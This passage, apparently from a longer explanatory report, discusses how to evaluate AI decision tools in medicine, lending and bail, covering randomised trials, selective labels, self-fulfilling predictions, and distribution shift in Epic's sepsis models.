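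The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in breast cancer screening. Under standard practice, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software estimated the risk in each scan and sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in the early results, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening found 29% more cancers.

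Finding more cancers is not always good, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) defines as cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. According to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), the trial randomised 105,934 women and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This met the researchers' goal of showing non-inferiority, meaning that the AI group did not do worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

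ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the same result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The rates do differ by 12%, but they amount to about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other. With numbers that small, the true effect could be anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Most of that gain comes from about 76 additional cancers found at screening, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or never, and the trial can't yet show how many women benefit from finding them now. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, according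 to epocrates. MASAI is therefore strong evidence that AI can save radiologists' time without causing screening to miss more cancers, but longer-term results are needed to show whether it reduces deaths from breast cancer.

### Accurate predictions, little detectable benefit

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimates which public-school students are unlikely to graduate on time, so that schools can help them early. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used nearly a decade of data to check both the predictions and their effects. They found that the system accurately sorted students by their risk of dropping out.

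To estimate the effects, the researchers compared students just on either side of the cut-offs between risk categories, much as the Stanford study did with patients. They found that the system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they couldn't reliably rule out that it had no effect. This doesn't prove that the system failed. If a warning mostly prompts a conversation with a busy school counsellor, the benefit may be real but too small to detect.

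Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently without individual predictions, by looking only at students' surroundings, such as their school and district. Where dropout risk is concentrated in certain schools, officials could send those schools extra money and teachers without scoring any students. Even if the warning system had clearly raised graduation rates, it would have had to do better than this cheaper option to be worth buying.

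Hospital warning scores have a similar history. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, reports that, outside intensive care, the common scores typically predict deaths with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.80. Studies of systems built around these scores find at best small and inconsistent reductions in unexpected deaths, cardiac arrests and intensive care admissions. The favourable trial in 74 hospital units is therefore encouraging but not typical.

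### What the users contribute

Most decision tools affect outcomes only through the people who use them. A poor tool can still lead to good outcomes if skilled users ignore its worst advice, and trusting users can act on a good tool's occasional errors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured both behaviors in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave people ten hard questions with an AI system's answers, choosing the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

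One experiment used visual puzzles in which participants had to find the missing panel of a pattern. People who saw a wrong answer from the AI then found the right one only 16% to 38% of the time, depending on what else the screen showed them. In another experiment, with logic questions from the American law school admission test, they did so 28% to 48% of the time. In some of the remaining cases, people rejected the AI's answer and chose a different wrong one, so not every failure was blind trust. The visual puzzles were also hard enough that people working alone solved just 24.6% of them, so many participants could not have known that the AI was wrong.

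The final accuracy of a person working with a tool depends on three numbers. If the tool is right in a share a of cases, the user accepts its right answers with probability g, and the user corrects its wrong answers with probability r, then

final accuracy = a × g + (1 − a) × r

On the logic questions, the tool's accuracy, a, was always 0.6. People who saw explanations written by a language model accepted 89.2% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, so their final accuracy was 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5%, or 72.5%. People who saw the AI's probability for each option accepted 55.0% of the right answers and corrected 35.0% of the wrong ones, for a final accuracy of 47.0%. The two groups' tools were equally accurate, but anyone who looked only at the final answers would think the first group's was much better.

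Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people in each group, and the explanations that worked well for logic didn't help with the puzzles. Nobody answered the logic questions without AI, so it is unclear how close to 72.5% people could have come alone. Current models would make fewer mistakes on questions like these. That would change the value of a, but a hospital would still need to know g and r to work out how good its tool is from how well its patients do.

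Dividing the credit into shares, such as 60% for the tool and 40% for the staff, often makes no sense. Suppose that a warning system and a round-the-clock response team together save ten lives a year. The team alone would save four, and the warnings alone would save none because nobody would respond to them. Adding the warnings to the team therefore saves six more lives, while adding the team to the warnings saves ten. These contributions add up to 16, although only ten people are saved.

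A hospital doesn't need to divide the credit between the team and the alerts to decide what to buy. If it already has the team, adding the alerts saves six more lives. If it has neither, it should compare the cost of the team alone, which saves four lives, with the cost of both. RWJBarnabas could have separated their effects by randomly choosing some hospitals to get the new teams first and the alerts later.

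### Running the tool in silence

A hospital can also test a tool before anyone relies on it. In a silent trial, the software runs on real patients as they arrive, but the staff don't see its output. Suppose the emergency department does this for three months, and its doctors send home 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a crisis. If the tool would have kept in 12 of those 20, along with 90 patients who turned out to be fine, the department would know that the tool can pick out patients its doctors miss, and roughly how many extra beds this would take.

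Silent trials are good at exposing practical faults. A tool that did well on old records may depend on a blood test that comes back an hour after the patient has left, or may produce so many alarms on a busy night that nobody could answer them. The trial also measures the tool's predictions before the tool can affect outcomes, without adding any risk to patients.

The trial can't show whether the tool would help. If the doctors had used it, the 12 patients might have had their crises in a hospital bed instead of at home, with the same result. The doctors might have overruled the tool on those patients, or trusted it on others whom they would otherwise have examined more carefully. The doctors also kept in patients whom the tool would have sent home, and the trial can't show how those patients would have done at home.

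Silent running is more useful when the hospital sends some of the alerts and compares the two groups of patients. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients in which the software produced alerts for everyone but sent them to staff for only some. The researchers could then compare patients with similar scores whose doctors did or didn't get the warning. Patients whose alerts were sent were more likely to get prompt extra care and less likely to die. But the alerts weren't sent at random, so differences between the groups of patients or their staff could explain some of the result. Randomizing would have taken very little extra work, since the software was already scoring everyone.

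## Which outcomes are missing, or changed by the tool itself?

Even a randomised comparison depends on finding out how each case ended, and a decision tool can interfere with this. When the emergency department keeps a patient in hospital because of its tool, nobody learns how that patient would have done at home.

### Loans nobody made

When a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome, the recorded outcomes are not a fair sample of all cases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a label being the recorded outcome of a past case. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether machine learning could improve on its loan officers' decisions. If the software would have refused a loan that an officer had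 approved, the company could check the repayment records to see who was right. But it had no repayment records for loans that the software would have approved and an officer had refused.

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for loans and loan officers approve 600. The lender then runs a tool on the same applications, and the tool would have approved 700.

| | Officers approved | Officers refused |
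|---|---|---|
| **Tool would approve** | 560, of whom 20 defaulted | 140, outcome unknown |
| **Tool would refuse** | 40, of whom 10 defaulted | 260, outcome unknown |

The officers' default rate was 30 out of 600, or 5%. The tool's list has 700 people, but repayment outcomes are known for only 560 of them, all of whom an officer had also approved. Of those 560, 20 defaulted, a rate of 3.6% that a company selling the tool might cite. The default rate for the whole list would be 2.9% (20/700) if the other 140 would all have repaid, and 22.9% (160/700) if none of them would have. It would match the officers' 5% if 15 of the 140 would have defaulted, but the records don't show whether the true number is above or below 15.

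A longer record doesn't help. With 100,000 applications in the same proportions, the range would still run from 2.9% to 22.9%.

The lender could try to estimate the missing outcomes from approved borrowers who resemble the 140 on paper. This fails if the officers refused people for reasons that never reached the file, such as an evasive answer about a previous job. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* warns that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail even without hidden reasons. These corrections typically give extra weight to the observed cases that most resemble the missing ones. If the officers turned down everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the approved group has no such borrowers to weight.

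A lender can estimate the missing outcomes by approving some of the 140 at random. If it approves 50 and five default, the default rate for all 140 is probably between 3% and 22%, which puts the tool's overall rate between about 3.5% and 7%. The lender loses money on a few bad loans, but it also finds mistakes that lenders have little reason to look for, because, as D'Amour notes, a default mostly hurts the lender while a needless refusal mostly hurts the applicant.

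### Learning from the most lenient judge

A court can't easily release a random sample of the defendants its judges think dangerous. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) instead use a method they call contraction, which relies on the fact that some judges already release more people than others.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 70 fail to return to court. A researcher uses the tool to rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, then removes the riskiest 200. That leaves 700, the same number the strict judge released, and the court knows whether each of them returned. If 49 failed to return, combining the lenient judge's decisions with the tool's results in 21 fewer failures than the strict judge's decisions, with the same number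 of people jailed.

The comparison is fair only if cases reach the two judges more or less at random, so that their defendants are equally risky on average. In that case, it doesn't matter that judges act on unrecorded information, which is the method's great advantage over matching defendants on recorded characteristics.

The method's main weakness is that its result reflects the lenient judge's decisions as well as the tool's. The judge had already detained 100 people, and the tool might have released some of them. The method also can't evaluate any policy that would release more than 90% of defendants. If even the most lenient judge detains everyone accused of a certain crime, there will be no record of what those people would have done if released. The method also depends on the caseload of one unusually lenient judge, which may be small.

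### Randomising the advice

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) randomise whether the judge sees the tool's recommendation, so their design doesn't depend on differences between judges. The judge still makes every decision.

The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge decides whether to release the arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate three risks: that the person will miss court, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns these estimates into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

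A judge setting bail can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, which the court finds out about. A false positive is requiring cash bail from someone who would have appeared in court and committed no crime on a signature bond. The court can't count false positives because it never sees what those people would have done otherwise.

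It can still work out how much the tool changes their number. The figures below are invented.

| Per 1,000 cases | Judge doesn't see the score | Judge sees the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, later rearrested | 180 | 170 |
| Signature bond, not rearrested | 570 | 590 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 240 |

Because the two groups were formed at random, about the same number of people in each, H, would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Without the score, 570 of them got a signature bond, so the other H − 570 got cash bail they didn't need. With the score, H − 590 people got needless cash bail. Nobody knows H, but it cancels out when we subtract, so the score prevented 20 unnecessary demands for bail. It also prevented 10 rearrests, for a total of 30 fewer mistakes.

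D'Amour shows that the whole comparison needs only two counts that courts already keep. If one false negative is as bad as C false positives, then

change in harm = (C + 1) × change in rearrests after signature bonds − change in signature bonds

With C = 1, the example gives 2 × (−10) − 10 = −30, the same 30 mistakes.

The method relies on two assumptions that randomisation doesn't guarantee. The first is that the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, which would be false if judges told people their scores and this changed how they acted. The second is that one case's score doesn't influence the next decision, though a judge might well learn from seeing the scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests to make this influence less likely. Their definition of a mistake also ignores whether cash bail would have prevented the crime. Some people pay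 bail and go home, so they could still offend.

The trial can't show exactly what would happen if the score decided alone, but it can put limits on the answer. Some people got cash bail from the judge but would have had a signature bond from the score, so their outcomes under the score's decision are missing, like those of the 140 refused applicants.

Having two groups narrows those limits. Suppose the lender had randomly assigned applications to two teams of officers, and the tool would approve 700 of every 1,000 applications each team receives. The first team approves 560 of its 700, of whom 540 repay and 20 default. The second team approves 580, of whom 530 repay and 50 default. The two sets of 700 are alike on average, so each must contain at least 540 people who would repay and at least 50 who would default. The tool's default rate is therefore between 7.1% and 22.9%. With the first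 team's records alone, the lower limit would be 2.9%.

### What the score added to the judges' decisions

The trial data cover 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 of them and decided without it in 943. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they didn't, so seeing it had some influence. But they demanded cash bail about equally often, in 26% and 25% of cases, although the formula recommended it in 36%.

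The recommendations did not significantly reduce the judges' mistakes, either false positives or false negatives, for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) describe these estimates as relatively precise, which makes a large benefit unlikely. However, the data are interim and cover about 40% of the cases enrolled, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final results.

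The limits on how the score would have performed alone were tight enough to show that it would have demanded needless cash bail more often than the judges did. Whether it would have been worse overall depends on C, which is how bad a missed court date or a crime is compared with a needless demand for bail. For missed court dates, the judges did better if C is below about 0.6, meaning that needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Many people would accept that weighting, since someone who can't pay may stay in jail. For violent crime, the judges did better if C is below about 2.9. If someone thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as needless bail, the data don't show whether the judges or the score did better by that standard. The score did not clearly do better at any value of C that the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

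Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the score's inputs to the language model Llama 3 and asked it to decide each case. It too would have imposed needless bail more often than the judges did. This test required no new trial, and researchers can compute any newer model's decisions for the same 1,891 cases and estimate bounds on how well it would have done.

### Withholding treatment from the wrong patients

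A tool can also change the outcomes that people later use to judge it. A self-fulfilling prediction helps bring about the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a tool that makes such predictions can harm patients and look more accurate as a result.

In one example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using it less. The centre builds a tool that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and decides to keep treating only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre keeps treating the patients who don't benefit and stops treating those who do.

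The paper gives no survival figures for this example, so the ones below are invented. Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast tumours. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive with or without treatment. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours, survivors | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
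| Fast tumours, survivors | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Overall survival | 50% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When a tool gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the better score and the share of patients who died who had the worse one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) use this formula in the appendix to an earlier version of the paper. Before the change, both shares are 60 out of 100, so the AUC is 0.60. Afterwards, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow tumours (75%) and 80 of the 120 patients who died had fast ones (67%), so the AUC is 0.71. The tool now distinguishes better between survivors and patients who died because its use caused 20 more deaths among patients with the worse score.

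The centre could make the same mistake even if it changed no outcomes. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it happens. Suppose doctors withdraw life support because a tool predicts death, and the patient dies. If the patient would have died anyway, the prediction did no harm. But the doctors can't tell this patient from one who would have lived, so they can't learn from either death whether the tool was right.

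### A rising AUC can mean harm or benefit

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their result for a deliberately simple setting. Patients fall into two groups, and neither group is certain to survive or to die. Before the tool arrives, doctors treat everyone or treat no one. Afterwards they treat one group and not the other, according to whether the predicted probability is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same.

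Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes, so only that group's outcomes can change. The AUC rises if the gap between the groups widens, either because the better-off group improves or because the worse-off group deteriorates. To tell which happened, we need to know whom the doctors treated before.

| Whom doctors treat with the tool | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
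|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre is in the first row. The patients who lost treatment were already the worse-off group, so a wider gap means they did even worse. If the treatment never harms either group, treating only those likely to do well can't lower the AUC. This result doesn't depend on how accurate the tool was on past patients, so a good validation study beforehand offers no protection.

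Real hospitals rarely fit this setting. Doctors usually treat some patients and not others before a tool is introduced, scores take many values, and staff don't always follow them. The mix of patients also changes, which can move the AUC for unrelated reasons. A hospital therefore can't safely use the table to infer harm or benefit, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only as a later check on tools deployed without a proper evaluation.

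The more modest claim, that a tool can do harm while its AUC holds steady or rises, depends less on the theorem's assumptions. If the centre's doctors had followed the policy for only half of the patients with fast tumours, 30 of the 100 would have survived. Overall survival would still have fallen, to 45%, and the AUC would still have risen, to 0.65, though both by less. In computer simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling cases without assuming extreme treatment effects, and in some of them the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They also found cases in which the treatment helped one group and hurt the other. The simulations still used two groups and an all-or-nothing earlier policy, and involved no patient data, so they can't show how often this happens in hospitals.

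Some tools used in practice could change the outcomes used to judge them. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. If these patients die untreated, their deaths can't show whether treatment would have helped.

### Staying calibrated

Checking the tool's calibration would have warned the cancer centre of a problem that the AUC did not show. The tool predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but after the change only 20% did.

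van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result about this. Suppose a tool's probabilities match what happened to past patients, and doctors then begin to use it to decide whom to treat. The probabilities will still match afterwards only if, for each group, the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment made no difference to the outcome. They conclude that a tool which is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. This is awkward for hospitals, which usually take stable calibration as good news.

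The conclusion is a little too strong, because it is based only on the predicted outcome. Suppose the centre had used the same predictions to stop treating the slow tumours. Survival would have stayed at 60% in that group and 40% in the other, so the tool would have remained perfectly calibrated. But 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them, which was the reason for using less radiotherapy. Stable calibration suggests that the tool hasn't changed survival, but a tool can be worth having for other reasons.

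With more realistic scores, stable calibration is weaker evidence even about survival, because patients with the same score can respond differently to the same treatment. If a new policy saves some of them and kills an equal number of others, the survival rate at that score won't change.

Retraining a tool to correct poor calibration can also remove a warning sign without improving outcomes. A developer who sees 20% survival where the tool predicted 40% may conclude that the tool is out of date and retrain it on the new patients. The retrained tool correctly predicts 60% and 20%. Because the centre still treats only the slow tumours, these predictions remain correct and overall survival stays at 40%.

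This is a small example of what Perdomo and colleagues named performative prediction in 2020, where using a prediction changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. They studied what happens when developers repeatedly deploy a model, collect the new outcomes and retrain it, including when its performance stabilises. A model can stabilise on predictions that are accurate only because of the harm it does, as the cancer centre example shows.

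*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how retraining could make matters worse over time. Its hypothetical case involves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on older records predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't receive it, and they die. The next version of the model is trained on those deaths and predicts a 0% chance. Meanwhile, ECMO may have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital won't find out because none of them receive it. This is the selective labels problem again, except that the model's own earlier predictions now determine which patients' outcomes with ECMO can be observed.

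*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. It adds that large datasets may include patients whose doctors had no AI prediction, or who were treated despite a poor one. These patients are the most informative, but there may be few of them, and doctors who treat someone despite a poor prediction often have a reason. If the doctors saw signs of strength that aren't in the record, those patients would have done better than average anyway.

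### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A tool that works well can look inaccurate. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to have a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and a steroid, and the drop doesn't happen. Anyone who later compares the predictions with the outcomes will count the warning as a false alarm.

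Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. If nobody acted, 40 of those 100 would have such a fall, as would 18 of the other 900. Staff act on the warnings and prevent 30 of the 40 falls.

| | Nobody acts on the warnings | Staff act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients whose blood pressure falls | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients whose blood pressure falls | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
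| Warnings that come true | 40% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The warnings have prevented more than half of all falls, but nine in ten warnings now appear to be wrong. If treatment lowered the flagged patients' risk to the same 2% as everyone else's, the AUC would drop to 0.5, no better than chance. Staff who see these figures may stop trusting the model, or the hospital may switch it off.

van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this possibility sheds new light on studies such as one from 2021 that tested a widely used commercial sepsis model on hospital patients. Poor accuracy after deployment may come from a poor model, but it may also come from one that is helping. The difficulty is that a company selling a poor model can offer the same excuse.

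Hospitals can check whether staff prevented the predicted falls by recording what staff did after each warning, as Balcarcel and colleagues recommend. Suppose the model predicted 40 falls among 100 flagged patients. If staff acted on only 10 of the warnings, they can have prevented at most 10 falls, so about 30 should still have happened. If only 10 happened, the model overestimated the risk. If staff acted on nearly all the warnings with a treatment known to work, prevention is a plausible explanation, but hospitals still need evidence that the treatment reduced the number of falls. A silent trial before launch would help, because it shows how often flagged patients fell when staff couldn't see the warnings.

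### What to monitor

The cancer centre and the sepsis ward would both draw the wrong conclusion from the AUC. Two other measures would have put them right.

| | Cancer centre | Sepsis ward |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Rises from 0.60 to 0.71 | Falls from 0.81 to 0.63 |
| Bad outcomes among all patients | Deaths rise from 50% to 60% | Falls in blood pressure drop from 5.8% to 2.8% |
| Treatment | Patients with fast tumours stop getting radiotherapy | Flagged patients get fluids and a steroid early |

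van Amsterdam and colleagues want monitoring to concentrate on these measures: how patients fare, and how their treatment has changed. A hospital should choose the groups it will track in advance and include everyone the tool scored, whatever it recommended. For a lender, the equivalent is to track refusals as well as defaults, and to keep approving a few of the refused applicants at random. The treatment figures matter because they show where to look. If doctors have stopped treating one group, that group's survival needs checking, however well the tool ranks patients overall.

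Regulators have put more emphasis on prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues report that American guidance on monitoring medical AI after deployment seems to focus on predictive performance, and that a European paper on AI in the development and use of medicines recommends monitoring only predictive performance. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a widely used checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, doesn't require researchers to say how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect a model's later performance.

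Developers can also avoid part of the problem by building a model that predicts outcomes under each possible treatment. From such a model, the cancer centre would have learned that patients with slow tumours have a 60% chance of survival with or without radiotherapy, while those with fast tumours have a 40% chance with it and 20% without. Doctors who saw those predictions would not have withheld radiotherapy from the second group on the grounds that it was useless. But building such a model requires data from large randomised trials, or records complete enough to show why doctors treated some patients and not others, and many hospitals have neither.

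Tracking outcomes also can't show what caused them, so both research groups prefer to randomise which clinicians, wards or hospitals get the tool. Balcarcel and colleagues concede that such trials are expensive and can take several years from planning to publication. By then the patients and their treatment may have changed enough that the model needs recalibrating and testing again.

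## Does a good record carry over to other places, users and years?

Suppose the emergency department runs a sound randomised trial, tracks every patient's outcome, and finds that the triage tool halves the number of crises. A hospital across town, with older patients and fewer nurses, then considers buying the same tool.

The trial's statistics can't establish whether its results will carry over to other settings. As Grote and colleagues explain, the usual guarantees about a tool's accuracy hold only if new cases come from the same source as the tested ones. A poll of 10,000 Ohio voters measures opinion in Ohio precisely, and a poll of 100,000 would be more precise, but neither measures opinion in Texas. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the cases a tool is used on and those it was built or tested on. This shift will also occur in the original department,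 because next winter's patients will differ from last summer's.

### What can change

The simplest change is in the mix of cases. Suppose the tool catches 95% of crises among patients under 65 but only 60% among older patients, whose infections often come without a fever. If younger patients account for 80% of the crises at the first hospital, the tool catches 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%, or 88%. If they account for only 30% at the second hospital, across town, it catches 70.5%. The tool catches the same share of crises within each age group at both hospitals, but a larger share of the second hospital's crises are among older patients.

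In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report how much the mix of patients can affect a model's AUC. They ran the newer of Epic's two sepsis models silently on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham, a hospital group based in Boston. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In 68% of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. They are fairly easy to rank below everyone else, which raises the overall AUC. A hospital that used the model only on admitted patients should expect an AUC closer to 0.75.

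The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, many of whose early symptoms lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. A tool that relied on those symptoms would start to misjudge patients with the same symptoms as those it used to judge correctly.

The links between clinical variables and an illness can also differ between departments of one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95.1% of the clinical variables it examined had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Part of that gap may reflect differences in patient numbers, since weak links are harder to detect in small samples. Simple scores with fixed rules became less accurate where the variables they use were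 less predictive, while machine learning models lost less accuracy.

Sometimes the patients stay the same but people use the tool for a different job, as happened with Epic's original sepsis model. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who helped test the model at the university, explains that its developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. They had therefore built a model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, whereas hospitals wanted a warning before clinicians did.

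Singh's team used a definition of sepsis closer to the official American ones and excluded scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported. Singh thinks Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients, though he doesn't think its analysis was wrong. Performance can also drop when the users change. Language models that did well on written medical cases failed to help members of the public with the same cases. A tool can also change its own future cases by altering how people are treated.

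### Epic's tools in other hospitals

The Michigan team's paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63. The model flagged patients in 18% of 38,455 hospital stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. It picked out 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, about one for every 38 patients it flagged.

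External validation means testing a tool on cases from somewhere other than where its developers built it. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected 22 external validation studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The table compares Epic's own figures with their results.

| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in outside studies | Range across sites and patient groups |
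|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (mostly or entirely the first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The average of 0.65 suggests that Michigan was not an unlucky exception. But two of the three sepsis studies come from Michigan, and the third covers nine hospitals in a single network, where the AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. For every model in the table, the differences between sites were much larger than chance would produce, so a hospital considering one of these models can't assume that it will get the average result. The averages may also be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results.

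Geographical distance seems to matter less than one might expect. The readmission model had an AUC of 0.69 in Switzerland, close to its average elsewhere. Its worst result, 0.51, came from 467 American patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital, an unusual group that the developers probably didn't design it for. Some tools also performed almost as well in new places. The Deterioration Index came within 0.01 of Epic's figure on average, as did a model that predicts deaths in intensive care in its only outside study.

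Models other than Epic's also often perform worse on outside data. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* reviewed 572 studies of machine learning in intensive care and found that only 84 tested their models on outside data. AUC fell by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases. Most of these 84 studies relied on two American datasets, so they provide little evidence about hospitals elsewhere.

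In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that the studies mostly covered first-generation models, that hospitals can tune the current sepsis model to their own patients, and that Epic already advises them to validate its tools locally. The spokesperson also pointed to an independent test of the newer model in four American health systems.

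That test supports much of the reply. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) analysed 227,091 hospital visits and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for the updated model. These aren't directly comparable with the 0.65 in the table, because the study included emergency patients who went home. On the same visits, the old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new model did better at all four sites.

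All four health systems had tuned the new model first, so the study can't show how well it works untuned. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of the included cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old model.

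The threshold for acting on a score didn't carry over either. Michigan and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta used nominally the same software, but to catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to act on scores of 14 or more, while Emory could use a threshold of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

### Learning the wrong clue

A tool can do well in testing by using a clue that is correlated with the right answer in the test data but not elsewhere. Grote and colleagues call this shortcut learning, and mention models that classify diseases from annotations in the margins of medical images.

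*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports an early experiment that shows how large the effect can be. The researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. The network reached an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two places but 0.82 on images from Indiana University. Networks could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the images by hospital alone would have given an AUC of about 0.86 on the combined test images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health.

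More recent sepsis models may rely on a subtler clue, a doctor's order for a lactate test. Doctors often order this blood test when they suspect serious illness, so the order is a sign of their suspicion. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the predictions made before the first lactate order, the newer Epic model's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Removing predictions made after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures caused no such fall.

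The restriction also changed which patients were in the comparison, so the whole drop can't be attributed to a shortcut. Wong and colleagues ran a similar check. They moved the cut-off for predictions back to the first lactate order, for patients who had one, and found falls of at most 0.02. The two studies handled patients and timing differently, and it isn't clear which figure is closer to the truth. A hospital that wants warnings before its doctors become suspicious needs to run this check on its own records.

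### Equal scores, different behaviour

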